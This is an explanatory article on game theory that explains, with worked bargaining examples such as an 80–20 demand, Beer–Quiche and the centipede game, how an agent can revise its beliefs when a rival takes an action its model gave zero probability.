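# How AI agents should revise beliefs when a rival does what they thought impossible

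## What it means to give a rival's action zero probability

When two parties bargain, bid or make threats, each acts on a model of what the other wants, can do and will probably do next. In game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, the standard account of learning is Bayes' rule, a formula for changing a probability when new evidence comes in. The rule gives no answer when the evidence is an event that the model gave zero probability. An AI agent that negotiates on somebody's behalf can run into this problem as easily as a human negotiator can. It still has to respond to the rival's unexpected move, which the rival may have chosen with the agent's reply in mind.

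A zero-probability action is one that an agent's model of its rival gave no chance of occurring. If the rival takes it anyway, the agent can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, because that would mean dividing by zero. Some theorists treat the action as a slip, others as a message, and others as proof that the model was wrong. Others propose that the agent commit to a reply in advance, or look for one that is safe whatever the action meant.

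### Where Bayes' rule stops

Suppose that agent A is about to divide 100 units with a rival, B. Some rivals cannot go back on a demand once they have announced it; call them bound. The others can, and are free. A's prior, its belief before any evidence, is that B is bound with probability 0.2. Suppose also that bound rivals put their opening offer in writing nine times out of ten, and free rivals three times out of ten. A receives a written offer. Bayes' rule gives

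P(bound | written) = P(written | bound) × P(bound) / P(written).

The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The bottom is the overall chance of a written offer, 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. A's belief that B is bound therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43.

Now suppose that A expects every rival, bound or free, to ask for 50, and B announces a final demand of 80. A's model gives this demand zero probability whether B is bound or free, so its overall probability is also zero. The formula becomes 0 × 0.2 / 0. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) stresses that a conditional probability has a value only when the event it is conditioned on has positive probability. Let q be A's belief, after the demand, that B is bound. Multiplied out, Bayes' rule requires only that q × 0 = 0 × 0.2. Every q from 0 to 1 satisfies this equation, so the rule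 does not require A's belief to fall to 0 or to stay at 0.2.

*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) distinguishes updating a belief from revising it. A player updates its belief after an expected event, but has to revise it after an event it gave probability zero, because the old belief was false.

### The 80–20 demand

How much A loses by revising its beliefs badly depends on the payoffs. If B asks for 50, A agrees and each gets 50. If B demands 80 and A accepts, A gets 20 and B gets 80. If A refuses and B is bound to its demand, the talks fail and both get nothing. If B is free to lower its demand, it does so after A refuses, and the two split the units equally.

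| A's reply to the demand for 80 | B is bound | B is free |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A 20, B 80 | A 20, B 80 |
| Refuse | A 0, B 0 | A 50, B 50 |
| Refuse, costly-bluff variant | A 0, B 30 | A 50, B 10 |

A game tree shows the same situation as a sequence of moves. First, chance determines whether B is bound or free, and only B learns the result. Then B announces a demand, and A accepts or refuses it. Each point where somebody moves is a node. Two nodes follow the announcement of 80, one with a bound B and one with a free B, and A cannot tell which it has reached. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable nodes an information set.

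Whether B is bound or free is its type, meaning a rival's private characteristics, such as its preferences or its ability to bind itself. The idea of types grew out of John Harsanyi's 1967–68 papers on players who are unsure about some feature of the game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) recounts. A strategy is a plan for what a player does at every point where it could have to act, including points it expects never to reach. A's strategy therefore includes a reply to a demand for 80 even if A is certain that nobody will make one.

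A bound B that announces 80 has made a commitment, a restriction on its own later actions that it cannot undo, while a free B has not. Either way, the announcement is also a signal, an action whose effect depends on what it leads others to believe about the sender. B gets its 80 only if A comes to think B is likely enough to be bound.

How likely is enough? Accepting gives A 20 for certain. Refusing gives A nothing if B is bound and 50 if B is free, which is 50 × (1 − q) on average. Accepting is at least as good when

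20 ≥ 50 × (1 − q), that is, when q ≥ 0.6.

With its prior of 0.2, A should refuse, since refusal is then worth 40. If the demand has raised A's belief to 0.9, refusal is worth only 5 and A should take the 20. In this example, the dispute over how to read B's action affects A's choice only through whether the belief q ends up above or below 0.6.

In the original set-up, a free B risks nothing by demanding 80, because a refusal leaves it with the 50 it would have had anyway. The costly-bluff variant, in the last row of the table, removes this awkward feature. A free B whose demand is refused now ends with 10, as if it had lost 40 in penalties or reputation by backing down, and a bound B has a fallback worth 30 if the talks fail. A's payoffs are unchanged, so the threshold is still 0.6. But a failed demand now leaves a free B 40 worse off, and a bound B 20 worse off, than if it had asked for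 half and received 50.

### Beliefs about moves that nobody makes

Game theorists usually analyse such a tree by looking for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is a set of strategies together with a set of beliefs. According to *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026), all versions of the concept require players to choose optimally at every information set, given their beliefs, and to use Bayes' rule along the expected path of play. The versions differ on off-path beliefs, which are beliefs at points that nobody reaches if everyone follows the expected strategies. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) required a solution to specify beliefs at every information set, including those off the path.

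A's belief about a demand it never expects to hear can help explain why nobody makes that demand, because players often avoid a move on account of the reply they expect. Suppose A forecasts that everybody asks for 50. If A would refuse a demand for 80, a bound B that made the demand would get 0 instead of 50, and a free B would get no more than the 50 it could get by asking for 50. Nobody has a reason to ask for 80, so the forecast holds. If only the off-path belief changes, so that q is 0.7, A would accept the demand. Every B would then rather ask for 80 than for 50, and the forecast fails.

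Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, has a case in which two off-path beliefs support two quite different outcomes. An established firm faces a possible entrant, which is strong or weak with equal probability. If the entrant comes in, the established firm can share the market, for a payoff of 50, or fight, for a payoff of 0 against a strong entrant and 60 against a weak one. In one equilibrium both types enter. The firm learns nothing from the entry, puts the value of fighting at 30 and shares. In the other equilibrium neither type enters. Entry now has probability zero, so Bayes' rule places no limit on what the firm would make of it, and Rasmusen lets the firm believe that anyone who did enter would be strong with probability only 0.1. Fighting is then worth 54, the firm would fight, and entrants stay out. (Any probability below one in six has the same effect.)

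Rasmusen finds the second equilibrium implausible because he sees no reason to believe that weak entrants would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. Still, that belief doesn't violate Bayes' rule, and since nobody enters, no evidence ever contradicts it.

*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) argues that the common defence of equilibrium as a self-enforcing convention fails for off-path beliefs, which are neither self-enforcing nor a convention because play never reaches the points where players would hold them. This matters in practice for agents that learn from experience. If every rival in an agent's ten thousand past negotiations asked for 50 out of 100, the agent has no observations of what follows a demand for 80.

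### Conditional probability systems

Ordinarily, an agent starts with one prior and computes its other beliefs from it. The standard repair is to specify from the outset what the agent would believe after each possible observation, including those to which it gives probability zero. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces the idea to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and credits the axioms essentially to Alfréd Rényi. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, used it to require that players in a game have no wish to deviate even after a zero-probability event.

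A conditional probability system gives a probability P(G | E) for every event G and every possible observation E. Given any E, the probabilities must behave like ordinary probabilities and put all their weight on E. And the beliefs for different observations must fit together: whenever G is part of F, and F is part of E,

P(G | E) = P(G | F) × P(F | E).

This is the chain rule. If P(F | E) is positive, dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule. If P(F | E) is zero, both sides are zero for any value of P(G | F), so the agent has to supply P(G | F) itself.

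The following example, simplified to three states, comes from *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021). Someone tosses a coin with part of its edge worn thin. It can land on a face, on the thick part of the edge or on the thin part. The agent is certain that it will land on a face.

| What the agent learns | Face | Thick edge | Thin edge |
|---|---|---|---|
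| Nothing yet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not on the thin edge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not on a face | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Neither on a face nor on the thick edge | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The chain rule determines the second row, where the observation had probability one, but not the third. The prior probability of the thick edge is 0, so the rule requires only that 0 = 7/8 × 0, which would also be true with 1/2 or 1/100 in place of 7/8. The 7/8 reflects a judgment about edges that is not in the agent's prior, which covers only faces.

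Dominiak and colleagues prove that any such system amounts to an ordered list of ordinary beliefs. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the first belief on the list that allows for the evidence. For the coin, the first belief is a face for certain, and the second is the edge with odds of seven to one. Merotto and Wolitzky use a similar ordering. They give each node in a game tree a whole number, called its degree of disbelief, and a weight relative to other nodes of the same degree. Within an information set, only the nodes with the lowest degree count. In the 80–20 demand, suppose that "B is bound and asks for 80" and "B is free and asks for 80" have the same degree of disbelief, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Then q is 0.6 and A is indifferent. If the bound case instead has degree 1 and the free case degree 2, q is 1 and A accepts.

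The system constrains how A revises its beliefs after the surprise. Suppose A settles on q = 0.5 when it hears the demand, and B then confirms the demand in writing. Bound rivals do this nine times in ten, and free ones three times in ten. Bayes' rule applies again from that point, so the probability that B is bound rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and A, which was about to refuse, should accept. An agent that made up a new belief after every odd event would not have to update this way.

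A conditional probability system does not determine q, however, as Merotto and Wolitzky show with a game of three firms. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and one that does not invest earns nothing. Two firms decide at the same time, and the third observes only one of them before it decides. All three expect everyone to invest, but the third firm sees that the firm it can observe has not. Investing will earn the third firm 1/2 if the unseen firm has invested and −1/2 if not, so it should invest if it thinks the probability that the unseen firm has invested is at least 1/2. Under sequential equilibrium, Kreps and Wilson's stricter concept, which treats surprises as independent slips or "trembles", the third firm must still believe that the unseen firm invested, and so it invests. A conditional probability system allows that belief, but it also allows the third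 firm to suspect that some shock has hit both of the others, and so not to invest.

Another way to fill the gap is to adopt whichever belief is closest to the old one among those the evidence allows, as agents do in *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023). If closeness is measured by ordinary straight-line distance, an agent that sees an event it gave probability zero ends up assigning equal probabilities to everything still possible. In the 80–20 demand, that makes q equal to 0.5, and A refuses. But q would be 0.5 whether the prior was 0.01 or 0.99, so although the rule always returns a number, that number ignores A's prior information about how many rivals are bound and may not deserve much trust.

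### Zero, nearly zero and never considered

One obvious suggestion is to follow the norm philosophers call Regularity, which gives every logically consistent proposition a probability above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the supporting argument that an agent violating Regularity can accept bets that it may lose and cannot win. The entry also sets out a serious objection. Someone who spreads her belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives probability zero to the coin being exactly fair, yet she doesn't seem incoherent. Likewise, an agent that spreads its expectations over every real number between 40 and 60 gives probability zero to each exact demand, including those it would find normal. Milchtaich observes that with a continuum of moves, play can reach a zero-probability point without anyone having deviated.

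The game with the 80–20 demand has only a few possible moves, so A could follow Regularity. Suppose A gives bound rivals one chance in 1,000 of asking for 80, and free rivals one chance in 10,000. Bayes' rule then gives a q of about 0.71, and A accepts. If the two probabilities are swapped, q is about 0.02. Dividing both by a million changes nothing, because only their ratio matters. With A's prior, q reaches 0.6 only if a bound B is at least six times as likely as a free B to make the demand. Small positive probabilities therefore guarantee an answer, but that answer depends on the ratio of two numbers so small that A will hardly ever have had the data to estimate either. Taking the limit as they shrink to zero does not help, because different ways of shrinking them give different limits.

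A very low probability and a strict zero differ less in practice than in the mathematics. Both require the agent to decide how to interpret the surprise, but an agent that assigns a very low probability has already done so, perhaps without noticing, while one that assigns zero has not.

An agent assigns no probability at all, not even zero, to an action it never conceived of. Suppose B deposits a bond with a third party and will forfeit it if B settles for less than 80, but A's model includes nothing that corresponds to bonds. A's game tree then has no branch for this action. A conditional probability system cannot supply a belief after the action, because it covers only observations that can be described using the states on A's list. A must first enlarge that list, a problem that game theorists call unawareness.

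### What one surprise leaves open

When B demands 80, three questions are easy to confuse: what A should now believe, what the demand reveals about B, and how B would react if A did something B thought impossible.

A needs a belief about B to choose a reply, even if it has learned nothing. If A decides that the demand was a slip that either type was equally likely to make, the demand reveals nothing about B's type, and q stays at 0.2. Rasmusen uses the term "passive conjectures" for beliefs that stay at the prior after a surprise. The demand might also reveal something other than B's type, such as that B thinks A gives in to final demands. A would then have learned a lot about B but still have no reason to change q.

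Before A moves, it has to predict how B would react to a surprise, which depends on B's beliefs. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, writes that whether a choice in a game is rational depends on the players' policies for revising their beliefs as well as on the beliefs themselves. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, include these policies in their formal description of a game. For each player, they specify a strategy and a full conditional probability system about the others' strategies and types, which together describe what the player would do and think even at points that play never reaches.

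The payoff table for the 80–20 demand already depends on a prediction of this sort, that a free B retreats to 50 when A refuses. But if B was certain that A would accept, then B gave refusal zero probability. When A refuses, B may decide that A has misunderstood, repeat the demand and let the talks collapse. If a free B retreats only half the time, and both sides otherwise get nothing, refusing is worth 25 × (1 − q) to A instead of 50 × (1 − q), so the threshold for accepting falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A's prior is also 0.2, so A would gain nothing by refusing even if it had learned nothing about B's type from the demand.

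## Reading the unexpected action as a mistake

People mistype numbers, and programs misread units. If B demanded 80 because of such an error, A learns little from the demand about what B wants or will do next, and can keep its existing model. This reading is reasonable because a model that has predicted thousands of negotiations correctly deserves some trust, and one odd offer is weak evidence against it. The reading also protects A from manipulation, because a rival that demands 80 in order to look bound gains nothing if A's belief stays at 0.2 and A therefore refuses. A can still plan ahead, because it expects B to return to its usual behaviour at the next move.

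### Small probabilities for every action

Selten's *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975) gave this reading a mathematical form in order to eliminate equilibria that rest on empty threats. In Rasmusen's simpler version of the entry game, the established firm earns 50 if it shares the market and at most 1 if it fights. In one Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others), the firm plans to fight and the entrant stays out. The firm loses nothing by planning to fight, because the entrant never enters. But suppose the entrant's hand trembles, so that it enters by accident one time in a thousand. Fighting then earns the firm at least 49 less than sharing, so the firm does better to plan on sharing, and the threat disappears.

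Selten's general procedure is to give every action at every point a small positive probability, find an equilibrium of the game with those errors in it, and then shrink the errors towards zero. A set of strategies that these equilibria approach as the errors shrink is called "trembling-hand perfect".

Kreps and Wilson used the same device to obtain beliefs. Their method starts with strategies that give every action a positive probability, so play can reach every information set and Bayes' rule yields a belief at each one. It then lets these strategies approach the ones under study, in which some actions have probability zero, and takes the limit of the beliefs. In a sequential equilibrium, the beliefs are a limit of this kind, and every strategy is optimal at every information set given those beliefs. Rasmusen notes that the beliefs need to be the limit for only one suitable sequence of errors,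 not for every sequence.

Selten's concept and sequential equilibrium treat caution differently. Suppose a player can take 2 for certain, or 2 only if another player makes no mistake. Under Selten's concept, the player takes the certain 2, since the other player might slip. Sequential equilibrium allows either choice, because players consider mistakes only at points where, as Milchtaich puts it, somebody has evidently deviated.

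For the 80–20 demand, let a bound B announce 80 by mistake k times as often as a free B does. Bayes' rule gives

q = 0.2k / (0.2k + 0.8) = k / (k + 4).

As before, only the ratio matters, so q stays the same as the error rates shrink.

| How many times as often a bound B slips (k) | q | Value to A of refusing | A's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 40 | Refuse |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25 | Refuse |
| 6 | 0.60 | 20 | Indifferent |
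| 9 | 0.69 | 15 | Accept |

The ratio k can also change as the error rates approach zero. If a bound B errs with probability ε and a free B with probability ε², then k is 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, and q approaches 1. If the two rates are swapped, q approaches 0. Every belief from 0 to 1 is therefore the limit of some sequence of errors, so Kreps and Wilson's condition excludes no belief about the demand in this game.

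### Which rivals slip more often

The natural default is to assume that both types slip equally often, which leaves q at the prior. Rasmusen gives this as the argument for passive conjectures, then describes a case in which it works badly. Ninety per cent of potential applicants to an economics PhD programme hate economics and ten per cent love it. A rejected applicant loses 1. Admission gives the university and the applicant 20 each if the applicant loves economics and −10 each if the applicant hates it. Suppose an application arrives when nobody was expected to apply. With equal slip rates, the university's expected payoff from admitting the applicant is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 = −7, so it rejects the applicant. Everybody foresees this, so nobody applies. Yet a hater loses by applying whatever the university does, while a lover could gain 20, so it seems odd to assume that both are equally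 likely to have applied.

Another possibility is that people take more care to avoid mistakes that would lose them more. In Myerson's "proper equilibrium" of 1978, as Milchtaich describes it, each mistake is far rarer than any that would lose the player less. A can estimate k by extending this idea to B's two types, if it knows how quickly mistakes become rarer as the loss grows. In the costly-bluff variant, a free B loses 40 if its demand is refused and a bound B loses 20. If the chance of a slip halves with every 10 units of loss, bound rivals slip four times as often as free ones, q is 0.5 and A refuses. If the chance falls by two-thirds with every 10 units, they slip nine times as often and A accepts. In the original set-up, a free B loses nothing by making the demand and a bound B loses 50, so the same assumption makes q almost zero.

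The accepting case has a further problem. The costs of 20 and 40 arise only if A refuses. If A accepts, asking for 80 is profitable for every B, so it is no longer a mistake.

Rasmusen objects to trembles because it may be hard to say why one should be more common than another. He suggests a model in which every action has a real chance of occurring, for instance because a few students enjoy filling in applications. This is attractive if the errors are real and somebody can count them. A company that runs a negotiating agent might have records of mistyped offers. But to tell a k of 4 from a k of 9, it would need a fair number of mistaken final demands from each type and would have to know afterwards which type made each one.

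### Bargaining with a deviator

The freedom to choose error ratios has large effects in longer negotiations. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, where the first doesn't know which of two types the second is. In a version where each player loses a fixed amount per round of delay, suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A loses 5 units per round, while B loses 10 if impatient and 2 if patient, and A considers the two types equally likely. A would get all 100 units if A knew B was impatient, but only 2 if A knew B was patient.

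If A interprets any unexpected refusal by B as proof of impatience, an agreement that gives A 80 is an equilibrium. When B refuses, A becomes certain that its rival is impatient and insists on all 100. A patient B can then do no better than offer A 95, which A accepts because waiting another round for 100 would cost it 5. B keeps 5 but loses 2 to the delay, so it ends up with 3 instead of the 20 it turned down. An impatient B would do even worse by refusing, so both types accept the original agreement.

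A has no reason to ask for more than 80 either. An impatient B would pay up to 85 to avoid a delay, but a patient B would answer that demand by offering 75. A expects this reply and draws no conclusion from it. A would get 85 half the time and 70, after the cost of the delay, the other half, for an average of 77.5.

With the same costs and the same prior, the same argument works for an agreement that gives A any share from 5 to 97. Delay can be part of an equilibrium too. Both sides can demand everything for six rounds and then settle on 38 for A, because whichever side gave way earlier would get a worse division. The belief behind these outcomes is consistent with trembles if impatient rivals slip far more often than patient ones.

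Game theorists call such beliefs optimistic conjectures, because the player who holds them always concludes that its rival is weak. Bikhchandani (1992), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information*, observes that optimistic conjectures support most of the sequential equilibria in models of this kind, and restricts beliefs to exclude these conjectures. Under Rubinstein's earlier restrictions, if B refuses and makes a counter-offer that is worth the delay only to a patient rival, A must conclude that B is patient. The equilibrium is then typically unique and depends on A's initial belief. With the numbers above, A asks for 10. An impatient B agrees, while a patient B refuses and offers nothing, which A accepts. An agent that had expected 80 because of an optimistic conjecture would get much less. To draw Rubinstein's conclusion, A must consider what B stood to gain, and so give up the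 idea that the refusal was an accident.

Some conclusions hold whatever the responder believes. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) consider a seller who names a price for an item whose quality the buyer can't observe. The buyer may infer almost anything from an unexpected price, but its estimate of the quality can't fall below what the seller's worst information would imply. At any price, the seller can therefore count on at least as many sales as it would make to buyers who assumed the worst. They use this lower bound to prove that, under certain conditions, every sequential equilibrium achieves at least a fixed fraction of the possible gains from trade. The guarantee is weak when the worst information is rare. In one of their examples, the seller receives bad news with probability t and the buyer treats every offer as a sign of bad news. As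 t falls, the gains shrink in proportion to t².

### The fewest deviations that explain the surprise

Milchtaich objects to building an equilibrium on one off-path belief when other beliefs are just as reasonable. He starts instead from minimal explanations. An explanation is a set of unexpected actions that would have brought play to the current point, and it is minimal if removing any action would leave that point out of reach. A player may rule out a response only if some other response is at least as good under every minimal explanation. In an *agnostic sequential equilibrium*, each planned action is optimal under all of these explanations. Milchtaich proves that a set of strategies meets this condition exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium with every belief system that trembles could generate, whereas Kreps and Wilson require only one such belief system.

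In his first example, player 1 can stay out or enter in one of two ways, L or R. Player 2 sees that player 1 has entered but not how, and replies l or r. The payoffs, which Milchtaich gave in a 2023 draft, are these, with α a positive number:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 replies l | Player 2 replies r |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1 gets α, 2 gets 2 | 1 gets α, 2 gets 2 |
| L | 1 gets 2, 2 gets 1 | 1 gets 0, 2 gets 0 |
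| R | 1 gets 2, 2 gets 0 | 1 gets 0, 2 gets 1 |

In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 stays out because player 2 would reply to entry with r. Player 2 would choose r because they would believe player 1 had entered by R. But entry by L is an equally simple explanation, and l is the better reply to L. Player 2 therefore can't rule out replying l, so player 1 might do better to enter if α is below 2.

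If α is above 2, player 1 stays out, because entering never yields more than 2. Player 2 never gets a turn, both explanations remain open, and neither reply is best under both, so no agnostic sequential equilibrium exists. Milchtaich resolves this by leaving player 2's reply unspecified. The solution is then a set of strategies rather than a single one, but it still predicts that player 1 stays out, which is all that anyone would observe.

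Leaving replies open can even make a prediction more precise. In another of his examples, a dollar bill is equally likely to be in a blue box or a yellow box. Player 1 knows which, and offers to sell the information to player 2, who may open one box and can expect to get 50 cents without the information. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, any price from 0 to 50 cents is possible, because player 2 may believe that every other price means the bill is in the blue box, and so refuse to pay and open that box. Under the agnostic concept, player 2 can't rule out paying an unexpected price of 40 cents, which would leave 60 cents. Opening the blue box would be worse than paying if player 1 had deviated only when the bill was in the yellow box, opening the yellow box would be worse in the opposite case, and choosing by coin toss is worth only 50 cents. Player 1 then has no reason to settle for less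 than 50 cents, so that is player 1's only possible payoff.

The result is less helpful for the 80–20 demand. There are two minimal explanations: a bound B asked for 80, or a free B did. If B is bound, A should accept and get 20 instead of 0, but if B is free, A should refuse and get 50 instead of 20. Neither reply is best in both cases, so A can't rule out accepting, and the forecast that everybody asks for 50 loses its support. The passive belief of 0.2 isn't a minimal explanation, since it supposes that both types might have deviated. The result fairly reflects that the arguments for refusing are inconclusive, but A still has to answer B. Milchtaich calls the principle of parsimony crude and allows that players' motives may be a reason to discard some explanations.

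Parsimony has one clear advantage for anyone who wants to treat surprises as slips. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that, contrary to Kreps and Wilson's claim, the beliefs in a sequential equilibrium need not fit any single conjecture about what the other players are doing. In their example, which Milchtaich retells, chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and they don't learn which. Whoever moves first can proceed or quit, and quitting gives players 1 and 3 a payoff of 1 each. If the first mover proceeds, player 2 either takes a sure payoff of 2 or guesses who moved first. Player 2 gets 3 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and a wrong guess gives the other two players 3 each.

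In equilibrium, players 1 and 3 both quit. Neither would quit if player 2 were too likely to guess wrongly in its favour, so player 2 must be willing to take the safe payoff of 2, which requires it to give each order a probability between one-third and two-thirds. No single deviation produces such a belief, so both player 1 and player 3 must have had some chance of proceeding. But then player 2 can't also expect the player who moves last to quit for certain, as the equilibrium strategies prescribe. Milchtaich proves that this conflict between beliefs about past slips and expectations of later play never arises under his minimal explanations, because everybody can go on following the original strategies.

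### The centipede game

Whether A should expect normal conduct after a surprise matters most when the surprising move breaks the rule A uses to predict conduct. The standard illustration is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In the short version below, B and A take turns, and the game ends as soon as one of them stops.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B stops at move 1 | 10 | 20 |
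| A stops at move 2 | 40 | 10 |
| B stops at move 3 | 30 | 50 |
| Nobody stops | 60 | 40 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At move 3, B stops because B prefers 50 to 40. A knows this, so A stops at move 2 to get 40 instead of 30. B knows that, so B stops at move 1 to get 20 instead of 10.

But suppose B continues, and A has to choose. The argument for stopping at move 2 assumes that B will act rationally at move 3, but by the same argument, a rational B would never have continued. A gains by continuing if the chance that B continues again is above one-third.

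Selten's model of trembles assumes that slips at different moves are independent, so B's first slip doesn't make a second more likely, and A stops. Independence is plausible when a player hits the wrong key, but much less plausible when a program has misread the payoff table, since it will probably misread the table again at move 3. Laboratory experiments have tested whether one slip predicts another. Designers of poker algorithms have used sequential equilibrium to improve play after an opponent's errors.

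The difficulty arises partly because players move in sequence. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, start from a result by Bernheim and Pearce about games that players analyse as a single choice of strategy. If rationality is common knowledge in such a game (everybody is rational, everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on), players choose strategies that survive the repeated deletion of inferior ones. In the centipede game, by contrast, A can see evidence against common knowledge of rationality before it has to act.

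Robert Aumann defended backward induction in 1995 by proving that if rationality is common knowledge when the game begins, B stops at move 1. He did not claim that rationality would still be common knowledge if B continued. The theorem is about players who never get to move 2, so an agent that finds itself there can't use it to predict move 3.

Philip Reny examined that situation in 1993. Suppose that at move 2 both players still believed each other to be rational, believed that they both believed this, and so on. A would expect B to stop at move 3 and would therefore stop now. B would have foreseen this and stopped at move 1, but B continued. So the common belief in rationality cannot hold at move 2. B may still be rational, because it may have expected A to continue. Reny showed that the same conflict arises in a wide class of games.

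Ken Binmore, in work from 1987 onwards, argued that A needs an account of how players come to make mistakes before it can predict B's next move. The mistakes might be independent slips, or they might come from a flaw in B's reasoning that shows up at every move, and the definition of a rational player doesn't settle which. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* proposes a stricter rule, that beliefs about a non-rational player should not exclude any non-rational strategy. A would then have to allow both that B always continues and that B slipped only once.

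Binmore's and Reny's points together give reason to doubt that the unexpected move was a mistake. If B thinks A might be puzzled enough to continue, B is choosing between a certain 20 and a gamble that pays 50 if A continues and 10 if A stops. The gamble is better whenever the chance that A continues is above one-quarter. A perfectly rational B could therefore make the opening move because A is likely to see it as a mistake that B will repeat.

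## Reading the unexpected action as a deliberate message

A capable rival seldom makes an important move by accident. People who make a final demand of 80 have probably discussed the figure, and a program that has priced its offers correctly for months is unlikely to misprice one by 30 units. Catonini (2019), in *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning*, argues that mistakes seldom explain important economic decisions, and that a player who leaves the expected path usually doesn't believe some part of what the others expect. A can then learn from the demand by asking which type of rival, or which plan for the rest of the game, would make it worthwhile.

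In game theory, forward induction means interpreting an unexpected action, where possible, as part of a sensible plan. In the centipede game, a player who uses backward induction predicts B's next move only from the payoffs still ahead. A player who uses forward induction also considers what B has already done and what B gave up by doing it.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps turned this idea into a test in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). The test applies to signalling games, in which a sender who knows its own type acts first and a receiver then responds. It starts from an equilibrium and an action that no type of sender takes in that equilibrium.

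1. For each type, find the best payoff it could get from the unexpected action, provided the receiver replies sensibly to some belief or other. If even that is less than the type's equilibrium payoff, rule the type out.
2. Suppose the receiver is sure that the sender is one of the remaining types. If some type would then gain from the action even under the worst sensible reply, the equilibrium fails.

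In *Lecture 3*, Wolitzky (2024) describes the sender's implicit speech: believe that I am one of the remaining types, because otherwise I would have no reason to do this.

The test works well for the PhD programme in the last section, where nobody was expected to apply. Step 1 rules out applicants who hate economics, so the university should admit anyone who applies. People who love economics then want to apply, so the equilibrium in which nobody applies fails.

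Cho and Kreps's example is a game called Beer–Quiche. A man at breakfast is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1. Another man sees what he orders and decides whether to challenge him to a duel. The first man gets 2 points for avoiding a duel and 1 point for having his favourite breakfast, which is beer if he is surly and quiche if he is a wimp.

| First man | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
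|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The second man gets 1 point for duelling with a wimp or for leaving a surly man alone, and nothing otherwise. He therefore wants a duel only if he thinks the other man is more likely to be a wimp than surly.

In one equilibrium both types order quiche. The second man learns nothing from the order, and he avoids a duel because nine men in ten are surly. If he saw a beer, he would decide that the drinker was a wimp and challenge him, which keeps surly men from ordering it. But a wimp already gets 3 from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer, while a surly man gets 2 from quiche and could get 3 from beer. Only a surly man could gain by ordering beer, so the second man should leave a beer drinker alone, and the equilibrium fails.

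In the other equilibrium, both types order beer, and the second man would challenge anyone who ordered quiche to a duel. A surly man already gets his maximum payoff of 3, so only a wimp could gain from ordering quiche. The threat is therefore reasonable, and this equilibrium passes the test.

The criterion has no such effect on the 80–20 demand. If A accepted, both types of B would get 80 rather than the 50 they get by asking for half, so step 1 rules out neither type. In step 2, A may still believe that B is probably free and refuse, and neither type of B does better by being refused than by asking for half. The forecast that everybody asks for 50 passes the criterion in both versions of the game.

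### D1 and the 80–20 demand

A sharper test, D1, grew out of the work of Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*. It compares how readily the types would take the unexpected action. Let D(t) be the set of sensible replies, including random ones, that would make the action strictly better for type t than its equilibrium payoff, and let D⁰(t) be the set that would make it exactly as good. The receiver must give type t probability zero if there is another type t′ for which

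D(t) ∪ D⁰(t) ⊆ D(t′).

In words, t′ strictly gains from the action under every reply that would make t even willing to take it.

A's reply to the 80–20 demand is the probability p that it accepts. In the original version, a bound B gets 80p on average from the demand and gains if this exceeds 50. A free B gets 80p + 50(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 50 whenever p is above zero. The costly-bluff variant changes only what B gets after a refusal.

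| Version | B's type | B's payoff if A refuses | B gains if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bound | 0 | 0.625 |
| Original | Free | 50 | 0 |
| Costly bluff | Bound | 30 | 0.4 |
| Costly bluff | Free | 10 | 0.571 |

In the original version, a free B gains from the demand whenever a bound B would be willing to make it. Under D1, A therefore attributes the demand to a free B, sets q to 0 and refuses, so the forecast that everybody asks for 50 holds. In the costly-bluff variant, a bound B would make the demand at a lower chance of acceptance than a free B would. A therefore sets q to 1 and accepts, so every B would rather ask for 80 and the forecast fails.

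A bound B is easier to tempt into making the demand, but the demand doesn't make it certain that B is bound. Suppose, in the costly-bluff variant, that rivals don't know how likely A is to accept, and that their estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever their type. Then 60% of bound rivals would make the demand, compared with about 43% of free ones, a ratio of 1.4. This raises q, A's probability that B is bound, only from 0.2 to about 0.26, so A should refuse.

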